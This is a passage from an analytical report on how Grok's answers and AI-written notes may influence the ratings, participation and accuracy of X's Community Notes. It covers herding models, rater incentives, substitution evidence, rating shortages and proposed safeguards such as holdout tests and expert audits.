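Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026) extended this research in *The marginal majority effect*, though they did not directly repeat the experiment. They reanalyzed three experiments on political preferences, factual questions and matters of taste to study why an early lead for the worse of two options sometimes lasts and sometimes disappears. They found that the outcome depends largely on the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when it moves just past 50%. If that jump is larger than the better option's advantage when the two are tied, the worse option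 can stay ahead indefinitely.

Suppose people choose the worse option 45% of the time when it is tied with the better one, so d is 10 points. If M is 20 points, half of the jump applies on each side of the tie, so people choose the worse option 55% of the time once it is barely ahead, and it stays ahead. If M is only 6 points, they choose it 48% of the time, and its lead shrinks. In the three experiments, lasting mistakes occurred mostly where M exceeded d.

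Community Notes has a comparable jump because contributors can see when a note's status changes from Needs More Ratings to Helpful. A verdict from Grok could act like an early upvote on a note that agrees with it. The size of the jump among raters is unknown in both cases.

Influence can distort an average even if nobody makes a systematic error. In the earlier example of an error that builds up, the crowd returned to its unaided verdict when the AI added no error of its own. That example assumed that everyone was equally easy to influence. Kontalexi, Gelastopoulos and Analytis (2025), in *Social Influence Distorts Ratings in Online Interfaces*, dropped this assumption in a model where each person's rating is a weighted average of their own opinion and the average rating so far. In the long run,

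**average rating = unaided average − Cov(λ, r) / (1 − average λ)**

Here λ is the weight a person gives to the displayed average, r is the rating they would give unaided, and Cov is the covariance, which is negative when people who would give low ratings are the most easily influenced.

Suppose half of the raters would approve a note and half would reject it. Supporters give the displayed average a weight of 0.2, while opponents give it 0.6. The covariance between approval and weight is −0.1 and the average weight is 0.4, so approval settles at 0.5 + 0.1/0.6, or 67%. Adding more raters doesn't fix this. The same would happen if an AI reported the crowd's current view to raters and the note's opponents trusted the AI more than supporters did. Kontalexi and colleagues also found that if people's openness to influence changes with the distance between the displayed average and their own view,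 a polarized crowd can settle at either of two averages, depending on a few early ratings.

Language models can't yet stand in for people in tests of herding. In *Bias Cascade* (2026), the researchers had 12 simulated readers vote in turn on a comment about library hours. The model that played the readers had learned that an initial upvote should attract more upvotes, but all 12 readers upvoted the comment whatever its starting score. The simulated juries in *Supernotes* can't show herding either, because they draw each rater's vote independently of the others.

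### Rewards for matching the outcome

X rewards contributors when their ratings match a note's eventual status, which gives them a reason to predict one another's ratings. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), new contributors need a rating score of 5 before they can write notes, and each rating that doesn't match the eventual status lowers their score.

*Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found that after the program introduced these rewards in September 2022, the share of raters on the less common side of the viewpoint line fell from 41.6% to 36.2%. Those who remained on that side moved closer to the center, and the share of this group's ratings that went to controversial notes fell by 7.5 percentage points relative to other raters. Among 1,202 people active before and after the change, the correlation between their ratings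 and those their viewpoints would predict fell from 0.79 to 0.53.

Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as strategic conformity. Their evidence fits that explanation but can't establish it, because the program also relaxed its definition of a helpful note around that time, and Elon Musk bought the company in October. They found that established raters shifted more than newcomers, which suggests that new arrivals don't account for the whole change. X might also have wanted a less partisan crowd. But raters who suppress their real opinions to protect their scores look the same in the data as raters who have become fairer.

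In Alimohammadi and colleagues' model, a rating is a weighted average of the rater's own view and the outcome the rater expects. AI could strengthen this conformity by giving everyone the same expectation. If raters used Grok's answer to guess how a vote would go, the more weight they put on the expected outcome, the stronger the feedback would be. This could happen even if they didn't believe Grok, as long as they thought other raters did.

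### Invitations to vote

An AI or a platform can change a crowd's verdict without changing anyone's mind, by affecting who votes. *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* (Taylor, 2013) summarizes an experiment by Taylor, Muchnik and Aral that separated this effect from opinion change. Artificial votes drew attention to comments and led more people to vote, but there was little evidence that they attracted a different kind of voter. Opinion change was therefore at least part of the reason the crowd's verdict shifted.

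An invitation to rate a note could be more selective. Suppose that half of the raters in each political camp trust Grok, and that a note repeats Grok's answer. Raters who trust Grok would approve the note 90% of the time, and the others 60%. If 20 people vote, half of whom trust Grok, average approval is 75% and the note scores 0.38 under the simplified formula used earlier, just below the cutoff of 0.40. If the invitation appears mainly where people are already reading Grok's replies, three-quarters of the voters might trust it. Approval then rises to 82.5% and the score to 0.43, even though no one has changed their opinion. The bridging algorithm detects nothing unusual because the shift is the same in both camps.

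X already directs contributors' attention. It alerts top writers to posts with enough requests, and Miller and colleagues describe the Notable Post Model and the Deletion Model as ways to focus ratings on the notes most likely to succeed. De and colleagues found that the raters on Collaborative Notes were unusually active and polarized. It is unclear whether X's invitations drew these raters or they would have sought out the notes anyway.

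The R Street Institute suggests steering raters toward writers whose notes usually succeed, and estimates that this could nearly double the number of corrections that reach the public. It counted 304 ratings per successful correction for AI notes and 908 for human notes, so steering raters this way would also send more of them to AI notes. Human notes would then collect fewer ratings, which alone would shrink their scores toward zero. Their success rate would fall, which would seem to justify sending them even fewer raters.

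### Coordinated rating

Groups of raters sometimes agree in advance how to vote, so their votes are not independent. Indicator's *Inside a pro-Conservative influence operation on Community Notes* identified five accounts that appeared to work together during the 2024 British election to remove notes from Conservative politicians' posts. An unusually high share of the notes they opposed stopped being shown publicly, although the group didn't always succeed and was sometimes right about the notes. Columbia Journalism Review's *As tech companies further embrace Community Notes, Tow Center speaks to contributors* also reported organized efforts to get approved notes hidden.

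*Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) used simulations to show that a small coordinated minority could hide helpful notes. Once the group was large enough, the algorithm's filter for unreliable raters failed to identify it. The simulated ratings matched the real number and distribution of ratings per note, but the raters' behavior was an assumption.

Widespread reliance on one chatbot would have a statistical effect similar to coordinated voting without anyone planning it, and it could be harder to detect. Coordinated accounts may reveal themselves by repeatedly voting together, but people who have all read the same wrong answer may have no connection to one another and may disagree about almost everything else. The bridging algorithm would therefore treat their agreement as especially trustworthy.

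## Whether AI answers drive volunteers away

*Fact-check? True!* (Wack and Warren, 2026) sampled 47,899 requests for Grok to verify posts on X in January and February 2026 and found a median wait of 59 seconds for an answer. The few posts that received a public note got it a median of 7.3 hours after the first question to Grok.

The substitution hypothesis, the sixth link of the loop, is that quick AI answers remove people's reasons to take part in Community Notes. A reader who already has an answer may not request a note, a contributor who sees the answer may not write one, and a rater may consider the matter settled and not vote. The AI would then have fewer requests, notes and votes to learn from.

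Grok can't replace Community Notes in every case, because the two systems serve partly different needs. Among posts that got a clear verdict in Wack and Warren's data, Grok judged 51.4% true. X never displays notes that confirm a post, so Community Notes could not provide a public answer for about half of these posts. Contributors still wrote 2,981 confirming notes on the questioned posts, but only other contributors could see them.

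### The months after Grok's launch

Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou tested for substitution in a working paper, *From Notes to Bots* (2026). According to Indicator, they used the three months before Grok's launch to project what participation would have been without it. Over the next three months, note requests, contributors, notes and ratings were all below the projection by statistically significant amounts. Renault and colleagues also saw fewer proposed notes after the launch and suspected substitution, but said their data could not establish a cause.

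Zhou and Hou's conclusion depends on the projection. Grok reached X at a single moment, so a before-and-after comparison cannot separate its effect from that of anything else that changed that spring. Bobek and colleagues date the launch to March 7, 2025, which would put the baseline between early December and early March. Those months may have been unusual because they included the winter holidays and a change of US president. If participation rose from 100 to 106 during a busy winter, a straight-line projection would reach 112 by June. A return to 100 by then would be 11% below the projection, even if Grok had no effect.

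A technical failure also fell within the three months after the launch. Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford (2025) report in *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* that notes briefly disappeared from X in May 2025 and the number of contributors dropped to 57% of its usual range. The outage alone probably doesn't explain the result, because a two-day outage would lower a three-month average by only about 1%.

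All four measures would fall together if Grok had replaced Community Notes, but also if the news were quieter or people used X less. Data on individual posts would be stronger evidence, and Bobek and colleagues found no significant link at that level between the number of Grok prompts and note requests. Wack and Warren found that among posts that people asked Grok about and that also received a note, the first note came after the first question 54.5% of the time. An answer from Grok therefore doesn't always stop people from writing notes, although this figure doesn't show how often it does.

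X now limits Grok's replies to paying subscribers when demand is high, which may have accidentally created a better test. If non-paying users request more notes during those periods, that would be much stronger evidence of substitution than a single launch date provides.

### A decline that began before Grok

Participation was already falling when Grok arrived. Wack and Warren counted about 1.05 million notes written in 2024 and 810,000 in 2025, a fall of 23%. Indicator compared the first ten months of each year and found 26% fewer notes but only 8.4% fewer monthly authors. The average active author therefore wrote about 19% fewer notes, which accounts for most of the drop.

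The decline wasn't universal, since the number of people writing notes in Japanese grew by 8% in 2025. More than half of all Grok prompts that spring were in languages other than English, so if Grok alone had caused the decline, it should have appeared outside English too. But the growth in Japanese is weak evidence against substitution, because the program may have been growing in Japan for other reasons.

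The table shows the share of new authors who were still writing notes a year later and whether Grok was answering public questions by then. The retention figures come from Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues.

| First note | Still writing a year later | Grok available by then? |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | 46% | No |
| Second half of 2023 | 40% | No |
| First half of 2024 | 34% | For the last four months |
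| Second half of 2024 | 31% | Yes |

Retention fell by six points, then another six, then three. If Grok had driven many writers away, the last drop should have been the largest. Grok could still have contributed, since the decline might have slowed even more without it.

AI could also discourage writers indirectly, by taking ratings and public attention away from their notes. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues tested whether publication motivates writers by comparing first-time authors whose notes scored just above 0.40, the cutoff for Helpful status, with those whose notes scored just below it. The two groups should be similar, except that notes above the cutoff were far more likely to have been published. Publication of a first note raised the chance of writing a second by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5, so the true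 effect could be zero.

Even the top of that range is too small to explain the loss of new writers. Indicator reported that the share of notes that X published fell from 13.1% in March 2024 to 8.2% in May 2025. If first notes followed the same trend, 4.9% of new writers lost the boost from being published. If losing it lowered each writer's chance of a second note by 23.5 points, the average chance would fall by about 1.2 points. The share of newcomers who wrote again within four months actually fell by 13 points, from 67% for those who started in January 2024 to 54% for those who started in February 2025. Years of unpublished notes might discourage people in a way that a study of first notes can't detect.

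The May outage also suggests that contributors don't write only to be published. More than half of the usual number kept writing while no reader could see their notes, although some may not have noticed the outage. They have other motives that a private answer from Grok doesn't satisfy. Earlier research has found that contributors like correcting people they disagree with politically, and several prolific writers told Indicator that they wanted to make the internet slightly better.

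### More published notes without more people

The best evidence against a decline in volunteering on X is the 86% rise in daily Helpful notes. Miller and colleagues take this rise as a sign that AI writing adds to human writing.

The R Street Institute also concluded that AI writers did not appear to be displacing people. Human contributors wrote about 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month from September 2025 to March 2026, while AI output grew from almost nothing. But most of the decline in human writing came before this period. Human output had stabilized below the 2024 average of about 87,000 notes a month.

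It seems to have remained near that level in June 2026. Miller and colleagues' figures imply that writers other than X's own AI proposed about 58,000 notes in four weeks, including a small number from other AI programs. The number of monthly authors has also been fairly steady, at around 40,000 since the second half of 2024, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. About 605,000 users rate at least one note in a month. Wikipedia has more than 250,000 monthly editors, over six times the number of people who write notes.

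Yet by September 2026, writers other than X's AI were getting about 16% fewer notes rated Helpful. If people were still writing about as many notes, a smaller share of them must have been rated Helpful. AI programs may have reached the easier posts first, or raters may have shifted from human notes to AI notes. Substitution could therefore be happening mainly when people vote on notes, so it wouldn't show up in counts of notes written.

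The number of published notes can grow even while volunteers do less, because AI notes have needed fewer ratings for each note rated Helpful. R Street found 908 ratings per Helpful human note and 304 per Helpful AI note. At those rates, a million ratings cast entirely on human notes produce about 1,100 Helpful notes, while a million split evenly between human and AI notes produce about 2,200. With the even split, volunteers could cast half as many ratings and X would still publish as many notes as before.

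This example assumes that the AI would keep its advantage as it took on more posts, which is doubtful because AI writers choose posts where they predict they will succeed. But it shows why the 86% rise is weak evidence about the health of the crowd. Indicator wrote in early 2026 that AI contributors had "somewhat camouflaged" the program's decline.

AI could also bring volunteers in. Miller and colleagues suggest that people enjoy rating a note that later appears in public, and that this could improve retention. In June, 29% of ratings on the Community Writer's notes went to notes that became Helpful, compared with 17% of ratings on top human writers' notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* suggests that Collaborative Notes may make it easier to take part, because proposing an edit is simpler than writing a note from scratch. X's Keith Coleman told Indicator that X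 built features for AI writers after the program's most enthusiastic users asked for them. None of this shows that AI has increased participation, but AI doesn't necessarily reduce it.

### Ratings as the scarce input

AI can write as many notes as X allows, but only people can rate them. The shortage of ratings began before AI started writing notes. According to DiResta and Mantzarlis, 88% of notes have the status Needs More Ratings, a share that has been fairly stable for three years.

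The balance between notes and ratings has nevertheless changed. The table converts Wack and Warren's yearly figures to monthly averages and counts each rating in the period when its note was written.

| | 2024 | 2025 | January to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes per month | 87,000 | 67,000 | 97,000 |
| Ratings per month | 6.5 million | 5.6 million | 4.9 million |
| Ratings per note | 75 | 83 | 50 |

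The totals leave out about 23 million ratings in X's data, probably on notes that their writers later deleted. Wack and Warren also warn that notes from 2026 have had less time to collect ratings. A generous correction would assume that September's notes had received no ratings when the data ended. The other eight months would then average 5.5 million ratings a month, about the same as in 2025, while the number of notes rose by 44%.

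Some of the fall in ratings per note comes from the Community Writer, whose notes each attracted about 40% as many ratings as other notes in June. The 605,000 active users each cast about eight ratings a month on average. R Street assumes that a rating takes a minute and a half, which makes roughly 12 minutes of work per person per month. A modest increase in effort could make a large difference, but only if X can persuade people to do more.

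To see what happens when notes grow faster than ratings, suppose volunteers cast 20,000 ratings a day, spread evenly across notes. One note in five is good, with ratings that average 0.6 above the overall mean in both political camps. The other four are weak and will never succeed. Under the simplified scoring formula used earlier, a good note needs 18 ratings to reach a score of 0.40.

| Notes per day | Weak notes | Ratings per good note | Score of a good note | Helpful notes |
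|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Left in place | 20 | 0.41 | 200 |
| 2,000 | Left in place | 10 | 0.32 | 0 |
| 2,000 | Deleted after 5 ratings | 30 | 0.46 | 400 |
| 3,000 | Deleted after 5 ratings | 13 | 0.36 | 0 |

In the second row, the number of notes doubles and none pass, because none gets enough ratings. Early deletion solves this by freeing ratings for the good notes. For the one good note in every five to pass, the five together need 90 ratings without deletion and 38 with it, so the same volunteers can handle about 2.4 times as many notes. If the number of notes grows beyond that, ratings run short again, as the last row shows.

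Ratings are uneven, so Helpful notes would decline gradually instead of vanishing. The decline also wouldn't be random across subjects. *The Laziness of the Crowd* found that people propose notes on difficult claims as often as on easy ones, but fewer people rate those on difficult claims. Each one-point rise in a claim's difficulty score was associated with about 6.5 fewer ratings, including about five fewer Helpful ratings. Not Helpful ratings didn't fall significantly. Good notes on difficult claims therefore tend to fail because people who would rate them Helpful don't rate them.

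AI notes also take up raters' time when the notes aren't needed. Between September 2025 and March 2026, raters marked AI notes as unnecessary 277,282 times, which R Street estimates took 6,900 hours. R Street proposes adding AI raters, with less weight than human ones, to help clear the backlog. The extra ratings would not add human judgment, which AI writing has made scarce.

### Stack Overflow, Reddit and Wikipedia

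Volunteers on other projects have had longer to react to chatbots. The best-known decline is at Stack Overflow, where programmers answer one another's questions. María del Rio-Chanona, Nadzeya Laurentsyeva and Johannes Wachs (2024) estimated that ChatGPT reduced activity there by 25% within six months. They compared the site with Russian- and Chinese-language counterparts, whose users had limited access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less capable at the time. These comparisons make their estimate more convincing than one based only on Stack Overflow's past activity.

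Other sites have changed less. *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT* (2026) compared information-seeking communities with control communities. Its margin of error rules out any decline larger than 3.4%. The paper also lists earlier estimates, including an 18.2% drop among casual users and an 8.3% drop in Reddit's advice communities. Evidently, people don't always stop asking other people questions that an AI can answer.

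The Reddit study also shows that other events can easily look like an effect of AI. In the summer of 2023, many communities restricted posting to protest Reddit's new prices for data access. In one group, posting rose to about 40% above the controls during those months. A study covering only a short period around the protest could have mistakenly attributed a large effect to almost anything launched at the same time.

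*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Liang Lyu and colleagues, 2025) compared Wikipedia articles that resembled ChatGPT's answers with articles that didn't. Among newly created, popular articles, those for which ChatGPT offered a close substitute lost more readers and more edits.

This suggests that requests are the most vulnerable kind of participation in Community Notes. A request resembles a question on Stack Overflow because someone wants an answer, and Grok supplies it. Writing a note is more like editing Wikipedia because it is meant to inform other readers. Grok's replies are a poor substitute for notes because few people see them, but an AI-written note under the same post is a close substitute. Rating has no real equivalent on the other sites, and losing it would hurt the program most.

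### When decline levels off

A model with two variables shows how the effects fit together. Let *L* be the share of volunteer effort that AI has caused people to withdraw, from 0 to 1, and *A* the quality of the AI's answers on the same scale. In each round,

**next L = s × A + k × L**

**A = A₀ − c × L**

The constants have these meanings:

- *s, substitution,* is the share of effort that people would withdraw if the AI were perfect.
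- *k, discouragement,* is how much further effort falls for each unit already lost, for example because notes no longer get enough ratings to appear.
- *c, dependence,* is how much the AI's quality falls when volunteers leave.
- *A₀* is the AI's quality with every volunteer still active.

The loop settles when L stops changing, which gives

**L = s × A₀ / (1 − k + s × c)**

In this model, the AI's dependence on volunteers slows the decline, because people have more reason to return when the AI gets worse. If they don't notice the change and keep judging the AI by its original quality, the term s × c disappears and more of them stay away.

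The table assumes that s is 0.2, A₀ is 0.8 and c is 0.5. These values are invented.

| Discouragement k | Effort lost if people notice | AI quality | Effort lost if they don't | AI quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 23% | 0.69 | 27% | 0.67 |
| 0.8 | 53% | 0.53 | 80% | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 0.40 | 100% | 0.30 |

The decline ends after a modest loss if discouragement is weak, but when it is strong, each departure prompts nearly one more. The AI's initial effect then matters much less than the reactions that follow. At a k of 1.2, each round's loss would be larger than the last, and no volunteers would remain after six rounds, even if the volunteers noticed the AI getting worse.

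The May 2025 outage allows a very rough estimate of k. When all public notes disappeared, the number of contributors fell by about 43%, which would correspond to a k of about 0.4. A permanent loss could discourage people more than a brief one. Still, the estimate is well below the level at which decline becomes self-reinforcing, and it is consistent with the fairly steady number of human notes since autumn 2025.

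It is less certain whether people would notice if the AI got worse. Only 30.4% of the Grok answers that Wack and Warren examined named a source or included a link, so most gave users no quick way to check them.

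## Safeguards and how to test them

X already labels AI-written notes for raters, limits how many notes each AI writer may submit and leaves approval to people. Most other safeguards against the feedback loop are still proposals, supported only by theory or by experiments from other settings.

### What an AI answer may cite

The simplest rule for the first link is to let AI answers cite only notes with Helpful status. This would have kept the draft behind the "No Kings" error out of Grok's search results, but it would not have kept out users' screenshots of the draft. The rule would be easy for X to apply because X stores every note's status. Miller and colleagues describe X's note writer in detail but not how Grok's public replies treat proposed notes.

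The main drawback is that about nine notes in ten would become unusable, including accurate ones. In the Boston case, the rule would also have excluded the contributor's correct note with same-day footage.

Helpful status isn't permanent either. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that X had shown publicly between November 2022 and June 2024, and found that 30.2% later lost the status. An AI would therefore have to check a note's status every time it cited the note, and its older replies could still rest on notes that X had since hidden. Other companies' chatbots would also be working from old information if they relied on X's data files, which give statuses 48 hours late. Published notes have taken an average of 26 hours to appear, so such a chatbot would typically receive a note's Helpful status about three days after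 the post.

A less wasteful rule would let the AI read unapproved notes as leads but not cite them as evidence. The AI would open a note's links, check whether they support the claim and cite the original source. If it mentioned the note, it would state the note's status and whether an AI wrote it. X can tell which notes an AI wrote because AI writers' accounts have their own enrollment code, "apiEarnedIn," which the R Street Institute used to identify them. The extra searching would make replies slower and more expensive.

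Even approved notes can make the AI's sourcing circular. In June 2026, the Community Writer used models from the Grok family to produce 52% of notes with Helpful status. If Grok cites one of those notes to support its answer, the note is not an independent source. A rule that counts all output from related models as a single source would prevent this, except when a person writes a note with Grok and submits it as their own.

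### Which posts get notes, and who writes them

At the second link, a filter trained on past success could stop sending whole subjects to note writers. Passing them a random sample of rejected posts, suggested earlier as a test of the filter, would also provide training data on neglected subjects. A 1% sample from the largest list would have been about 200 posts a day in June 2026. Notes on these posts would fail more often, however, and the failures would reduce the writer's quota unless X exempted them.

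Quotas restrain weak AI writers at the third link, but they apply to each account, and one operator can run several. Capping each operator's share of notes would close that gap but considerably reduce coverage. Of every 100 Helpful notes in June, X's own Community Writer produced 52 and everyone else 48. If X limited its program to a quarter of the total and the others' output stayed the same, the program could contribute only 16 notes, and the public would see 64 notes instead of 100. The loss would be smaller if other writers covered some of the abandoned posts and their notes received the ratings that now go to X's.

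When AI accounts wrote 13.9% of Helpful notes, the R Street Institute was already worried that a few unknown operators could give the notes a consistent slant, or leave a gap if they quit. It suggested that X reward or require openness from AI writers. X's release of the Community Writer's code partly provides this, because it lists the accounts the program has used. A cap would need the same disclosure from every operator, because otherwise one company could register under several names.

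Separate ownership doesn't guarantee independent judgment. In Kohli's experiment, nine language models from seven families were worth only about two independent votes. Five companies running the same model with the same search engine might add little variety, so a cap by model could matter more than a cap by company.

Li and colleagues propose grouping nearly identical notes and showing raters a small, varied selection. This would require fewer ratings and stop repetition from looking like agreement, but the grouping software would determine which notes raters saw.

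### Voting before seeing the AI's answer

Blind rating would weaken the fifth link by hiding Grok's replies until a contributor had voted. The evidence is indirect. In Glickman and Sharot's face experiment, people changed their minds in about a third of disagreements after seeing an AI's answer. But blinding can't help with raters who have already read the thread or asked a chatbot in private. It would also hide correct answers, which made people more accurate in the same researchers' experiment with moving dots.

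A two-step rating could retain some of that benefit. Contributors would rate the note, see the AI's answer, and then could revise their rating. X would use the first rating to score the note and keep the second for research. The difference between the two would measure the answer's influence but probably understate it, since people may not like to reverse a rating they have just given.

X could also give less weight to raters who tend to make the same mistakes, so that ten of them count as fewer than ten. Li and colleagues note that platforms already try to detect coordinated accounts and limit their impact. In the simulations from *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, a coordinated group making up only 5–20% of raters could hide helpful notes.

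Shared reliance on a chatbot is harder to correct for, because people who check the same good source also vote alike. To discount only shared errors, X would need to know which past votes were wrong, and it can't determine that from the ratings.

Discounting raters because of their viewpoints would be a mistake. Chuai and colleagues found that the number of ratings rose by 39.3% from the four hours before a note first appeared publicly to the four hours after. Ratings became more favorable among people who usually agreed with the note's writer and less favorable among those who usually disagreed. When Chuai and colleagues reran X's algorithm without the ratings from people who usually disagreed, the scores of notes that had disappeared rose substantially. They conclude that polarized or strategic voting, more than poor quality, made these notes disappear.

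But removing people who mostly vote against a note will raise its score whatever their reasons, and the bridging algorithm is designed to take such people into account. Some notes would also lose their status without any backlash, because a note that crosses the cutoff partly by luck tends to fall back below it. Still, the jump in ratings suggests that publication changes the crowd's behavior. The data end in July 2024, before Grok or AI note writers could have affected the ratings.

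### Training on ratings the AI hasn't influenced

Slower retraining, a safeguard for the fourth link, gives people more time to find a mistake before the next model learns it. But in the simple model of how an error builds up, it doesn't change the error's final size. With a feedback strength of 0.8, a recurring 2-point error still grows to 10 points, though it takes more months.

Retraining in smaller steps helps when raters push back against the AI. In the earlier example, approval fell by 1.2 points for every point added to the forecast, and each round of retraining overshot by more than the last. If each round had moved the forecast only halfway toward the latest result, the forecasts after 50% would have been 47.5%, 47.75% and 47.73%, the last of which is almost exactly correct.

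A reserve of uninfluenced ratings would reduce the built-up error itself. Let w be the weight that training gives to ratings from people who haven't seen the AI's output. With feedback strength b and a recurring error e, the forecast settles at a distance from the crowd's unaided view of

**e / (1 − (1 − w)b)**

The table uses an error of 2 points and a feedback strength of 0.8.

| Weight on uninfluenced ratings | Final error |
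|---|---|
| 0 | 10 points |
| 10% | 7.1 |
| 25% | 5 |
| 50% | 3.3 |
| 100% | 2 |

Because w is a weight and not a share of the data, developers could collect a small reserve and give it a large weight, though their estimates would be noisier.

Such ratings are hard to find. Ratings from before March 2025 predate Grok's public replies, but a model can't learn about current events from them. Human authorship doesn't guarantee that a note is free of AI influence, since some notes written by people linked to Grok's account. To collect recent ratings of this kind, X would need to deliberately withhold the AI's output from some raters.

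### Expert audits

Even a perfect reserve would show only what people think unaided. To find out whether notes are true, experts need to check them against outside evidence. The experts should work from a random sample of notes without knowing who wrote each one or how it was rated. The sample should include unpublished notes, because an audit of only published ones would miss good notes that raters rejected.

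The best-known audit, the JAMA study of COVID-19 notes, was small and covered one subject. According to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues, medical professionals judged 205 notes and found 98% accurate, one percentage point above the figure Miller and colleagues give. With a sample that size, the true rate could be from about 95% to 99%. The study also appeared more than a year before X admitted its first AI note writer, so it provides little evidence about AI-written notes.

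Regular audits would need larger samples to detect a gradual decline. X would need about 750 notes per audit to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 97% to 94% between two audits. The R Street Institute's central assumption is that professional fact-checking takes one hour per note at $55.11, so each audit would cost about $41,000. Having a second expert check every note would double the cost.

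### Measuring feedback strength

A platform can measure how strongly its AI influences the crowd by withholding the AI's output from a random share of cases (a holdout). X ran a similar experiment when it tested the bridging algorithm. People who saw the selected notes were 25–34% less likely to like or repost misleading posts than a control group.

To test Grok's effect on raters, X could hide its public replies from contributors on a random tenth of posts. Grok would still answer the person who asked, so analysts could compare posts with hidden and visible replies on which it had reached the same verdict. The design of a counterfactual oracle uses similar random hiding, but to train the AI rather than to measure its influence.

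Feedback strength is then

**(approval with the answer visible − approval with it hidden) / (AI's forecast − approval with it hidden)**

If Grok's answer supports a proposed note, we can treat it as a forecast of 100% approval. Suppose raters approve such notes 60% of the time when the answer is hidden and 68% when it is visible. Showing the answer raised approval by 8 points out of a possible 40, so feedback strength is 0.2. This is an average over all raters, including those who never read the answer. If only one in five read it, approval among those readers rose by about 40 points.

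The required sample depends on how much approval varies from note to note. Votes on the same note aren't independent, so analysts should count notes, not votes. An 80% chance of detecting a difference of δ takes about 16σ²/δ² notes in each of two equal groups, where σ is the standard deviation of approval across notes. The table assumes that σ is 25 points and that X hides a tenth of the answers, so the hidden group is smaller and the visible group larger than with an equal split.

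| Feedback strength | Difference in approval | Notes with answer hidden | Notes with answer visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8 points | 90 | 780 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 350 | 3,100 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 1,400 | 12,500 |
| 0.02 | 0.8 | 8,700 | 78,000 |

Miller and colleagues' figures imply that X received about 3,500 proposed notes a day in June 2026. If one in ten was on a post where Grok supported the note, X could detect a feedback strength of 0.2 in three days and 0.05 in 40 days, so dangerously strong feedback would be the easiest to find.

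X could run a stronger test by hiding Grok's replies from a random half of raters. Both halves would rate the same notes, so differences between notes would cancel out. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 45 points, about 800 notes with 20 ratings each could detect a 2-point difference. But this test would miss any influence on the notes themselves, since a writer who had read Grok's reply could repeat it in a note that both groups see.

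In either design, the same people should stay in the hidden group long enough for a gradual effect to appear, because raters may come to trust an AI over months. Either design must also account for X having two AI systems that act on the same raters. Randomly assigning raters to see Grok's reply, the Community Writer's note, both or neither would separate the two systems' effects.

Withholding the note would also test the sixth link, by showing whether people write more when the AI doesn't. The Community Writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts in four weeks. If people write notes on about 30% of such posts, a 10% holdout over the same period could detect a change of about 2 percentage points in that rate. But fewer posts would be corrected. The program had notes rated Helpful on 3,637 posts in those weeks, so up to 360 posts would have gone without one. Delaying its notes for a few hours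 would do less harm and still show whether people wrote their own.

### X's random second notes

X already selects a random 10% of posts on which the Community Writer may submit general-purpose Grok's note as well as CN Grok's. X's developer guide limits each account to one note per post, so the second note presumably comes from another of X's accounts.

This can't replace a holdout, because every post in the comparison has at least one AI note. It could answer narrower questions, such as whether a second AI note takes ratings away from the first or makes people less likely to write their own notes. If both drafts passed the filters on half of the 40,000 posts, about 2,000 posts got two notes and 18,000 comparable posts got one. Those numbers would be enough to detect a change of about two percentage points in the first note's success rate, which is roughly 9%.

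Outsiders can't run this analysis properly with X's public data. They can identify the Community Writer's accounts and find posts with two of its notes, but some of those second notes are revisions. The files that the R Street Institute used contain notes, statuses, enrollment records and ratings, but not rejected drafts, so a researcher can't tell which posts with one note also had a second draft that passed and was held back at random. Comparing posts with two notes to all the others would be misleading, since posts on which both models produced a good draft are probably easier to correct.

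The public data also don't show which raters read Grok's reply, or who saw a note and chose not to rate it. X could publish the random assignments and the list of eligible posts after the test ends, without revealing anything about individual raters.

X occasionally shows notes to randomly chosen users and publishes their ratings, marked "population_sampled." Comparing these with ordinary ratings could reveal whether an unusual group has been doing most of the voting. The comparison can't show what people would think without AI, because the randomly chosen raters may also have read Grok's answers.

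### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte used those randomly sampled ratings to test a different remedy, aimed at the shortage of ratings. His rule keeps X's formula but also publishes a pending note if volunteers have backed it more strongly than they backed several notes that X published in the past.

The rule compares notes on four measures for each side of the viewpoint line: the strength of support, the strength of opposition, the number of ratings, and the number of ratings from people far from the center. Support and opposition depend on how far each rating departs from that rater's usual leniency. A note qualifies if it meets four conditions:

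1. On all eight measures, its evidence is at least as good as that of five earlier Helpful notes.
2. No earlier Not Helpful note had evidence at least as good on all eight.
3. Its total support is worth at least about eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass if one more strongly negative rating arrived from either side.

The rule compares only how people voted, so an earlier note about football can be a precedent for one about vaccines.

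Laprevotte took his precedents from notes written before November 10, 2025, and replayed the ratings on 857,256 later notes in the order they arrived. He measured quality as the share of Helpful votes among the randomly sampled raters' Helpful and Not Helpful votes.

| Published by | Notes | Helpful share among random raters |
|---|---|---|
| Both X and the precedent rule | 69,074 | 92.0% |
| X only | 22,596 | 86.5% |
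| Precedent rule only | 35,945 | 85.8% |

Using the new rule alongside X's own method would have increased the number of published notes by 39.2%. On notes that both published, the rule was faster by a median of 0.9 hours and an average of 9.3 hours. The average was higher because X took very long to publish some of them. X eventually rated only 31 of the added notes Not Helpful. The rule also did better than lowering X's cutoff to publish about as many notes, although a looser version of X's newer second scorer added slightly better notes than the rule did.

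These results are good evidence that X is wasting ratings. But the added notes had a median of 50 ratings, so the rule mostly makes better use of ratings people have already submitted. It does little for the large group of pending notes with fewer than ten ratings. The quality measure also tracks approval rather than accuracy.

Publishing notes on the basis of past verdicts can't strengthen the feedback loop by gradually lowering the standard, with each publication serving as a precedent for a slightly weaker one. Any note that matches one of the rule's publications must also match the five earlier notes that justified that publication, so the new note would have qualified anyway. As long as the list of precedents stays frozen in 2025, the rule also preserves a standard that comes mostly from notes people wrote.

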